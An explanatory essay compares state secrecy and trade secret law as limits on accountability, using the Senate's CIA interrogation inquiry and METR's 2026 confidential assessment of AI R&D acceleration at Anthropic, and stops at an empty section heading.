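# Trade secrets versus state secrets in holding AI developers accountable

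## What state secrets and trade secrets are, and who polices each

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can check the explanation and impose a consequence. It becomes difficult when the decision-maker says the reasons are sound but secret. Intelligence agencies have long said this, and governments have built rules around it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now say it too, under a different body of law. Agencies withhold state secrets, meaning information whose disclosure would harm national security, while companies withhold trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

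In 1948 a US Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia on a flight to test secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians who died aboard sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused on grounds of national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal even though no judge had read the report.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, the make-up of its training data and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited competition and safety, but readers could not check how much of the omission either reason justified.

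### How the United States classifies information

Classification is an official's formal decision that information is a state secret, with a level of secrecy, a reason and a date for review or release. In the United States, presidents set most of the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), military regulations governed classification until 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt issued an order on military and naval installations, and presidents have set the standards by executive order ever since. Congress has legislated only on some kinds of information, most notably by creating a separate system for nuclear secrets.

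The classification order now in force is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Donald Trump did not replace it in his first term, and Joe Biden had not done so by early 2023. A later presidential order on data sharing, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data*, gave agency heads 45 days to report which of their policies lead to needless classification. The 2009 order remained in force after that review. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that supervises the classification system, still treated it as the source of the rules.

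Classification starts with an official who holds "original classification authority". The president and vice president hold it, as do agency heads and other officials the president designates. They can delegate it in writing to subordinates identified by name or position. Each holder must take yearly training, which covers how to avoid classifying too much. Officials who miss the training lose the authority until they complete it, unless a superior grants a waiver.

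That official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A company's own research therefore normally falls outside the order. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, among them military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or economic matters relating to national security. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause. The expected damage sets the level:

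- Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage to national security;
- Secret, for serious damage;
- Confidential, for damage.

An official who has significant doubt about whether information needs to be secret must leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, the official must choose the lower one. A classified document carries its level, the identity of the classifier, a concise reason for classification and an instruction for declassification. Markings also show which passages are classified, so that the rest can circulate.

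Section 1.7 bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. An official who breaks these rules knowingly, wilfully or negligently faces the same range of administrative sanctions as one who leaks, from a reprimand to dismissal.

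For every decision, the classifier also sets a date or event that ends the secrecy. If no earlier date fits, the default is ten years, which the classifier can extend to 25. At 25 years, records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically, even if no one has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt specific information on nine grounds, such as the risk of exposing a human source or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Most exempted records come out by the fiftieth year. The names of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer, as can other material in extraordinary cases. To keep anything secret past 75 years, an agency needs the approval of an appeals panel.

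People who think a secret is no longer justified can contest its classification. Anyone with lawful access to the information can challenge it internally, and agencies must give them an impartial review and protect them from retribution. A member of the public can request a "mandatory declassification review" by describing a document precisely enough for the agency to find it. The agency must then release whatever no longer meets the standard for classification, unless another law justifies withholding it. Documents in pending litigation, certain operational files and papers of the sitting president's staff are exempt from this review.

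Appeals on both routes go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members are senior representatives of the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. Its decisions bind the whole government, and only the president can reverse them. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals awaiting a decision in August 2026, over half of which had reached the panel because an agency missed its own deadline. The director of ISOO can also order an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the rules, and that order can be appealed to the president.

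The executive order gives nobody a right to sue. But a person can request a record under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 and challenge a refusal in court, where a judge decides from scratch whether the exemption for properly classified information applies.

### Clearances, leaks and the last word

A security clearance is official permission, granted after vetting, to see classified information where the work requires it. Under the Obama administration's order, a person needs three things: a favourable decision on eligibility, a signed non-disclosure agreement (a contract not to reveal confidential information) and a "need-to-know", which the executive branch determines. A clearance alone therefore doesn't entitle someone to see any particular file. For exceptionally vulnerable information, a few senior officials can set up "special access programs" with stricter conditions and fewer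 readers. An agency that revokes a clearance rarely has to defend the decision, because the board that hears federal employees' appeals usually cannot review it. Courts can still hear constitutional challenges.

According to the Congressional Research Service, no single American law bans all leaks of classified information, so prosecutors have to fit each leak under a narrower statute. The main one, the Espionage Act of 1917, covers national defence information and carries up to ten years in prison. A person who passes secrets to a foreign government's agent can face life imprisonment and, in some circumstances, death. Someone with authorised access to a covert agent's identity can be imprisoned for up to 15 years for exposing it. The government can also enforce non-disclosure agreements as contracts. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let it collect the profits of a book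 that a former CIA employee had published without submitting the manuscript for review.

The president heads the classification system. The Supreme Court has traced the power over classified information to the president's role as commander in chief, but has never ruled directly on how far Congress may limit it. In July 2026 President Trump claimed a broad version of this power. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports his statement and a former official's warning that careless declassification could expose cyber tools and endanger lives. The intelligence committee of either house of Congress can also vote to publish classified material it holds after notifying the president. If the president formally objects within five days, the question can go to the full chamber.

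### The state secrets privilege

Classification governs what officials may release. A separate doctrine, the state secrets privilege, lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit. The standard statement of the privilege is in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

The widows had asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of three surviving crew members. The trial judge ordered the government to hand over the documents so the court could decide whether they contained secrets. When the government refused, the judge treated its negligence as established and awarded damages, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment and set out how courts should handle the government's claims of secrecy.

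Only the government can claim or waive the state secrets privilege. The head of the department that controls the information must consider the matter personally and then make a formal claim. The judge must decide whether the circumstances fit the claim without forcing the government to disclose what the privilege protects. If the circumstances show a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would reveal military matters that ought to stay secret, the judge should accept the claim without demanding to see the document, even in private.

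How closely a judge should examine the government's claim of secrecy depends on how much the other side needs the evidence. Here the Court thought the need was weak, because the Air Force had offered to let the widows question the surviving crew on everything except classified matters. But once a judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no need for the evidence outweighs them. In criminal cases, the government can withhold evidence material to the defence only by letting the defendant go free. The justices refused to extend that rule to civil suits in which the government is the defendant.

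In 1953, the Court could have let the widows' damages stand or had a judge inspect the report in private, according to FAS's *In the Name of National Security*, a notice of constitutional scholar Louis Fisher's book of the same name.

### What counts as a trade secret

A company does not need an official's decision to keep something secret. In the United States, it can rely on both state and federal law. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute drafted in 1979. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made trade secret theft a federal crime, and its definition of a trade secret builds on state law, as FindLaw's *Federal Protection of Trade Secrets* explains. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 then gave owners the right to sue in federal court. Both federal acts now form one chapter of the United States Code, which the World Intellectual Property Organization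 (WIPO) publishes in its collection of national laws.

Federal law treats any form of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information as a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

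The chapter does not list reasonable measures, so a court asks whether the ones a company took were enough in the circumstances. Companies usually point to non-disclosure agreements, passwords, restricted access and confidentiality markings. An owner does not need to keep the information perfectly secret and can share it with employees, suppliers or outside examiners who promise to protect it.

No agency registers or approves a trade secret, and the owner need not write down a reason or an end date. Protection lasts as long as the information meets the two conditions, which may be a few months or more than a century. The only time limit in the federal chapter applies to the owner, who must sue within three years of discovering the misappropriation or of when reasonable diligence would have revealed it. Outsiders review the claim only if a dispute reaches court, where a jury may decide it.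 The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal trials in the western states, divides the definition into three elements: actual secrecy, reasonable measures and independent value.

Trade secret law also gives only limited protection. It forbids theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of confidence, but it allows a rival to work out the same thing independently or to take apart a lawfully bought product to see how it works.

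An owner who proves misappropriation can obtain an injunction and compensation for losses and for the other side's unjust gains, or a reasonable royalty instead of that compensation. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award additional damages of up to twice that amount. In extraordinary circumstances, it can order property seized before hearing from the person who holds it. It cannot bar people from taking a new job merely because of what they know. An owner who brings a claim in bad faith may have to pay the other side's legal fees, which is the closest the chapter comes to penalising owners for claiming too much.

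Besides the civil remedies, there are two federal crimes for stealing trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) distinguishes them by the thief's state of mind. For ordinary theft, the thief must know that the act will injure the owner to someone else's benefit, and the penalty is up to ten years in prison. For economic espionage, the thief must intend or know that a foreign government will benefit, and the penalty is up to 15 years. Organisations face fines of up to $5 million for ordinary theft and $10 million for economic espionage, or three times the value of the stolen secret if that is more.

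The chapter has no counterpart to section 1.7 of the executive order, so it does not forbid companies to use trade secrecy to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. However, it does not restrict lawful government activity, and it gives immunity to individuals who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to an official or a lawyer. American courts also treat trade secrets as property, which gives owners a constitutional argument against laws that force publication.

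European trade secret law is based on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which required member states to align their rules with it. Its definition of a trade secret is close to the American one. The information must be secret, meaning that people in the relevant field do not generally know it or have ready access to it; it must have commercial value because it is secret; and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Employees' ordinary experience and skills do not count as trade secrets. Independent discovery is lawful, and so is reverse engineering unless a contract validly prohibits it.

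The European Union went further than Congress to protect the public interest. Its lawmakers stated that trade secret protection should not cover disclosures that serve the public interest by revealing directly relevant misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity. They also left intact any law that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities. The directive harmonises civil remedies and sets no criminal penalties, according to the notification to the World Trade Organization in WIPO's collection.

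### Why AI developers rely on trade secrecy

The alternatives to trade secrecy suit AI developers poorly. A patent gives its holder an exclusive right for about twenty years, but the applicant must publish the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it. American courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, so it is doubtful whether many mathematical methods can be patented. Patents are also hard to enforce, because rivals train their models in their own data centres, where a patent holder can rarely see which methods they use.

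Copyright protects the wording of computer code but doesn't stop anyone from writing the same method in different words. It is unsettled whether copyright also protects a model's weights, which no human author writes. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.

Trade secret protection, by contrast, begins at once and requires no filing fee or publication. In the directive's preamble, the European Union observed that businesses of every size value trade secrets as much as patents and other intellectual property, and linked them to the returns from being first to market. If a company's lead over its rivals may last only months, that head start is most of what it has to protect. But trade secret law does not stop a rival from independently finding and using the same method, or researchers from taking their general skills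 to a new employer. Developers therefore add contracts, which can cover confidential information that would fail the statutory test.

Much of what goes on inside a developer can qualify:

- **Weights.** A company can sell access to a model over the internet while keeping the file of weights on its own servers. If it posts the weights for download, they stop being secret.
- **Training methods.** The selection and order of the data, the design of the rewards used in training and the settings of a training run are all "methods" or "processes" in the statutory sense.
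- **Compute.** The amount of computing power behind a model, its cost and the arrangement of the chips are technical and financial facts from which a rival could plan its own spending.
- **Failed experiments.** The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act expressly covers negative results, because proof that a process does not work can save a competitor the expense of trying it.
- **The existence of a capability.** This is the least obvious candidate. A rival who learns that an unreleased model can do something knows that the goal is reachable and worth the money, and that knowledge may have economic value for as long as few people share it. Protection ends when the company announces the capability or releases the model that has it.

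An outsider who wanted to test a developer's account of its own safety decisions would often need several of these same items.

### The two sets of rules side by side

The systems can overlap. If a developer produces information for the government under contract, an official may classify it, while the company's own methods remain trade secrets.

| | State secrets (United States) | Trade secrets |
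|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | An official with original classification authority, who records a level, a reason and an end date | The owner; a judge or jury tests the claim only if a dispute reaches court |
| **What qualifies** | Information under government ownership or control, in one of eight categories, whose disclosure could cause damage that the official can describe | Business or technical information that the owner reasonably protects and that has value because others lack it |
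| **How long it lasts** | Ten years by default and up to 25; exemptions can extend this to 50 or 75 years, and occasionally longer | For as long as it stays secret and valuable |
| **Who may see it** | People with a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need-to-know | Anyone the owner admits, usually under contract; courts, under confidentiality orders; authorities with a legal power to obtain it |
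| **What a leaker faces** | Loss of clearance, job or profits; up to ten years in prison under the main Espionage Act provision, and life or death in some cases of spying | Injunctions and damages; in the United States up to ten years in prison for theft, or 15 where the thief means to benefit a foreign government |
| **Who can overrule the secrecy** | ISOO or the appeals panel, subject to the president; a judge in a freedom-of-information case; a house of Congress, for material its intelligence committee holds | A court that finds the test unmet; a legislature that requires disclosure, within constitutional limits on taking property |

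## The US Senate's investigation of CIA interrogation

The two congressional intelligence committees, which sit outside the executive branch, are the strongest check on American state secrets. The Senate's committee grew out of a temporary inquiry in 1975, when senators under Frank Church of Idaho examined the conduct of the intelligence agencies, from assassination plots to spying on opponents of the Vietnam War. Some senior senators had preferred not to investigate. Patrick Leahy recalled that John Stennis, then chair of the Armed Services Committee, had berated Church for proposing the inquiry and said that he could find out what he wanted but did not really want to know everything. Leahy was speaking in the Senate after Dianne Feinstein's *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (2014), a speech about the CIA's treatment of its overseers. On 19 May 1976 the Senate voted 72 to 22 for a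 permanent committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. The House created its own a year later.

Senate Resolution 400, reprinted with its amendments in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, sets out the committee's powers. The committee has up to fifteen members, with a one-vote margin for the majority party. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, and it pays its staff from Senate funds. Bills that authorise spending by the CIA and other agencies go to the committee, so an agency that refuses to cooperate risks trouble with its next budget.

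Under the Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), the committee itself also decides which of its staff need to know a secret. It sets the clearance level they need in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. Staff must agree under oath to follow the committee's security rules even after they leave. The senators on the committee may read every paper it receives.

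The committee's power to publish classified material comes from section 8 of the resolution. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), an article on a blog about congressional law, follows the procedure step by step:

1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. It consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders and then notifies the president.
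3. After five days it may publish, unless the president objects personally and in writing, gives reasons, and certifies that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
4. If the president objects, the committee or the two leaders acting jointly may refer the question to the full Senate.
5. The Senate debates in closed session and votes in open session. It can approve publication, forbid it, or leave the final decision to the committee.

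A president can therefore delay publication but cannot veto it. If the full House does not approve the committee's recommendation to publish, the matter goes back to the committee for further review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025).

By August 2014 the full Senate had apparently never voted under section 8. The section's drafters had expected such votes to be rare because the two sides would normally compromise first. In the 1976 debate, no senator questioned the Senate's right to publish classified information without the executive's permission, according to Point of Order's *Does the Obama Administration Challenge the Senate's Authority to Release Classified Information* (2014). James Abourezk raised the only constitutional objection, that the procedure deferred too much to the executive branch.

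### What the CIA had told Congress

The CIA began holding and interrogating terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad in 2002. For four years it briefed only the chair and vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, and even they learned little. Feinstein released the committee's findings in a speech, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014). It describes how Bob Graham, who chaired the committee in 2002, asked questions after his first briefing. The agency put him off until he left the committee at the end of the year.

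In May 2004, after photographs showed American personnel abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, testified that the agency's interrogations did not resemble this abuse. Feinstein called this false. The full committee first heard of "enhanced interrogation techniques" on 6 September 2006, hours before President George W. Bush disclosed the programme to the public. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, mentioned a "tummy slap" and presented the techniques as minimally harmful.

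A December 2007 *New York Times* article prompted the investigation by reporting that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations two years earlier. The committee had not known the tapes existed. CIA emails later showed that officers destroyed them shortly after agency lawyers raised the concern that Congress might find out. Hayden assured the senators that written cables described the sessions well enough, and offered to let staff read them. The staff spent months reading thousands of cables and found that the interrogations were brutal, went on around the clock, and bore little resemblance to those Hayden had described in his briefing. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full inquiry.

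The committee had subpoena power throughout the programme but made little use of it because it did not know which records to ask for.

### The agreement on access to records

The committee wanted the CIA to deliver its records to the Senate, as in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, instead proposed that Senate staff read them on computers at a building the agency leased in northern Virginia. The staff also wanted the documents unredacted, including true names and prison locations. The agency agreed after the committee said it would issue a subpoena, according to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014).

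In letters in June 2009, the committee asked for its own network drive. The only CIA staff with access would be technicians, who could not share its contents with colleagues unless the committee agreed. Panetta replied that other CIA staff working on the review would also need access, for example to load and redact documents. The two sides never signed a final agreement.

The CIA had contractors read each document several times before releasing it, partly to check whether the president might claim executive privilege, a right to withhold some internal communications. The documents came without an index. In May 2010 Senate staff noticed that some had disappeared. Feinstein said the agency first denied removing them, then blamed its contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. The CIA had withdrawn about 920 documents. It said it had released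 them by mistake before the privilege check, and it eventually returned most of them. The agency apologised, and the White House agreed that documents should not be removed again.

Meanwhile, a criminal investigation deprived the committee of witnesses. In August 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder expanded the prosecutor John Durham's inquiry into the destroyed tapes to cover the treatment of detainees as well. Anyone who spoke to Senate staff now risked legal trouble, and the CIA would not order its employees to talk. Kit Bond, the Republican vice chair, cited the same investigation when he withdrew the minority from the study. The majority's staff continued without doing their own interviews, relying on documents and on records of interviews that the CIA's inspector general and oral history programme had already conducted.

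According to the foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), a small group of staff went through more than six million pages between early 2009 and late 2012. On 13 December 2012 the committee approved the study by nine votes to six and sent it to the executive branch for comment.

### The search of the committee's computers

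In 2010 the staff had found drafts of an internal CIA summary of the same records, later known as the Panetta review. Feinstein said that it acknowledged significant wrongdoing, including points that the CIA later disputed in its official reply to the study in June 2013. By then most of the drafts had disappeared from the committee's system. The staff took a printed portion to a safe in the Senate. They blacked out names and locations themselves, without first submitting the pages for the CIA check that the access letters provided for.

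Accounts still differ on how the drafts reached the committee's side of the network. Feinstein said the staff found them with the search tool the CIA had supplied, while officials told PBS that a glitch in the agency's firewall had let them through. The CIA considered the drafts privileged and suspected a security breach. Between 9 and 12 January 2014, two of its lawyers had three technicians search the committee majority's drive for copies. John Brennan, by then the CIA director, told Feinstein about the search on 15 January.

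In February the agency's acting general counsel referred the Senate staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. From 2004 to 2009 he had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation programme, and the committee's study named him more than 1,600 times. Feinstein told the Senate that she saw the referral as a potential effort to intimidate her staff.

The CIA's inspector general investigated the search. An inspector general investigates and audits a government agency from within, with some protection from its head. Under a 1989 law, the president appoints the CIA's inspector general with the Senate's consent, and only the president can dismiss them. The CIA director may halt an investigation to protect vital national security interests but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees. Inspectors general can take complaints from employees, demand internal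 records and refer possible crimes to prosecutors, but they cannot discipline anyone.

In July 2014, the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) found that all five employees had acted improperly and that the three technicians had lacked candour in interviews. It found no factual basis for the accusation against the Senate staff. It also found that the CIA's Office of Security had kept investigating after Brennan ordered a halt, and had read some of the staff's emails. The security officers did not know of Brennan's order, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014). The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side.

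Brennan then convened an accountability board, which rejected the findings against all five employees and recommended no discipline. The board reasoned that no signed agreement governed the network and that CIA staff had searched the committee's side before, sometimes at the request of Senate staff. Senate staff had also accepted a warning at each login that the agency might monitor their use. The board conceded that the agency had wrongly read five of the staff's emails, which it considered inconsequential, and it criticised the inspector general for keeping poor records of interviews.

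Although the missing signature left the rules unclear, the committee had asked in writing for a drive that CIA staff would not search. The director of the CIA, the agency under investigation, appointed the board that judged the matter. The inspector general had established most of the facts within six months but could not impose any consequences. CIA technicians could not have searched the drive so easily if the records had been in the Senate, as the committee originally wanted.

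### From the vote to publication

On 3 April 2014 the committee voted to send the study's executive summary and findings to President Barack Obama for declassification. Point of Order's *SSCI's Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate's Prerogatives* (2014) reproduces a committee staff statement that gives the vote as 11 to 3, though Feinstein later put it at 12 to 3. According to the statement, the committee did not invoke section 8, so it was asking the executive branch for permission.

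On 1 August the administration returned the summary with about 15 per cent blacked out. Feinstein objected that the redactions hid facts that supported the findings. The committee negotiated for four months with the White House, the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA, so the agency had a say in how much the public could read about its own conduct. According to a letter from the White House counsel, the two sides worked through more than 400 of the committee's requests, which brought the redacted share below 7 per cent. The committee published the summary on 9 December 2014.

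The law professor Marty Lederman defended the committee's choice as a courtesy between branches that saved section 8 for a deadlock. Point of Order replied that the executive branch had already had the study for sixteen months, and that future administrations would cite the episode as a precedent for letting the president decide. Obama supported publication in principle, so the case doesn't show whether the Senate would have overruled a president who opposed it.

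### What the committee found, and the replies

*Read the Senate Committee's summary on CIA interrogation and detention* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2015) gives the length of the published summary as 499 pages. The full study has more than 6,700 pages and 38,000 footnotes. The committee identified 119 CIA detainees, at least 26 of whom did not meet the agency's own standard for detention. Interrogators kept one detainee awake for up to 180 hours, and another died at a CIA site in November 2002, probably of hypothermia.

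The committee also tested the CIA's main justification for the programme, that coercion produced "otherwise unavailable" intelligence which stopped attacks and saved lives. Staff checked 20 successes that the agency had cited, some of them only in classified briefings, against the records, which was possible only with access to the files. None supported this justification, because in every case at least one of three things was true: the intelligence agencies had information from another source that led to the success, the detainee's information had played no part in it, or the plot did not exist or posed no real threat.

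Secrecy had also kept information from people inside the executive branch. A CIA email from July 2003 records a fear that Secretary of State Colin Powell would "blow his stack" if briefed. The agency gave its inspector general false information for a 2004 review and assured Justice Department lawyers of safeguards that interrogators did not routinely follow. Some CIA officers doubted that the techniques worked, but people outside the agency did not hear about their doubts.

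In its June 2013 response, the CIA admitted serious management failures but said it had corrected them by early 2003. The committee found that they lasted until the programme ended. The agency denied that it had systematically misled the government. It said that detainees who underwent the techniques had provided useful intelligence, and that no one could know whether other methods would have obtained it. After reading the response, the committee corrected one point in the study and noted its remaining disagreements with the CIA in the text.

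Republican senators Saxby Chambliss, Richard Burr, James Risch, Dan Coats, Marco Rubio and Tom Coburn published dissenting views with the summary. They criticised the majority for not interviewing anyone involved, and held that the programme had saved lives. Feinstein answered that the records dated from the time of the events, and that the earlier interviews covered the questions her staff would have asked. The lack of new interviews weakens conclusions about what officials believed or intended. It matters less for the 20 test cases, because dated documents can often show whether the agency had the information before an interrogation began.

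### What stayed secret

Feinstein did not seek release of the full study in 2014 because the long review required would have delayed the summary. Document Afterlives, an online archive at the City University of New York, lists the full study as still classified. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the study belongs to Congress, which exempts it from the Freedom of Information Act. It also emerged that year that the CIA inspector general's office had destroyed its copy. An agency spokesman told reporters that another copy was on an unopened disk in a vault at headquarters (Government Executive, 2016).

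Holder closed Durham's inquiry in 2012 without bringing charges, and no CIA official has faced prosecution for the programme's abuses. The clearest consequence was a 2015 law that made the limits on interrogation permanent, as Feinstein had asked Congress to do in her foreword to the study. Obama had ended the programme by executive order in 2009, but a later president could have reversed that order.

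### The powers behind the inquiry

The Senate's investigators depended on four powers, which also provide a measure for overseers of private companies:

- Compelled records: the overseer can demand original documents, unredacted, from an organisation that would rather keep them.
- Cleared readers: people whom the overseer chooses may read the secrets, and the organisation cannot dismiss them.
- Independent funding: the overseer's money comes from somewhere other than the organisation under review.
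- A route to publication: the overseer can make its findings public even if the organisation objects.

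## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

METR had none of these powers by law when it examined the internal records of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in the second half of 2026. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California. An evaluator is an outside organisation that examines a developer's models, records or safety claims. METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it, and Anthropic could remove non-public information from whatever METR wrote.

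METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A model that helps build its successor could shorten the time between generations, which would give outsiders less time to learn what a new model can do before the company starts using it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had invited METR's researchers while it prepared to sell shares to the public.

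### What Anthropic let METR see

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI. METR's list of what it received, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from the main stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

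Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could turn down individual requests but gave METR more than the evaluators had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and worked entirely from records and interviews. The dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees were among the most useful records, because they let METR place models that the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

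Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and price the use of their models. METR used most of them to analyse the data. METR is funded by donations, and its *Updates* page records about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR came closer to matching the Senate committee's independent funding than any of the committee's other three powers.

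On 15 October, while the assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised embedded evaluators in an essay the month before. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge does not entitle an evaluator to any particular document, and Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions.

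Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. It would therefore show the material to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they could. This is confidential access, in which an overseer may use secret material but not publish it.

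METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) sets out rules for such material that resemble a small classification system, with six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A developer still has to trust METR's security. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) reports two incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

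The agreement gave Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report before publication. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. It could still tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any of its findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

### About twice the earlier rate

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace.

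The evidence that METR could publish centres on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR used Anthropic's version of the index, including scores for unreleased models, and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both report a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this figure. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to compare. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

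Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic had also gone through a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

The unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz points out that with only the released models, one could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which in his view made that argument untenable. An outsider who relied on public releases could therefore have missed the acceleration.

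METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. The staff had no consensus on AI's share.

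In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and many quick experiments produce nothing useful.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. He reads METR as implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. But METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it.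 Publishing it might therefore not have settled the question.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to move faster. Withholding such details serves Anthropic's business, and it also fits Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down. As with OpenAI's silence about GPT-4, an outsider can't tell how much of the secrecy is due to each motive.

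METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that this table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. As a result, METR wrote, readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic could redact any non-public information without identifying the damage that disclosing each passage would cause, which an American official must do before classifying something.

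### How the terms had developed

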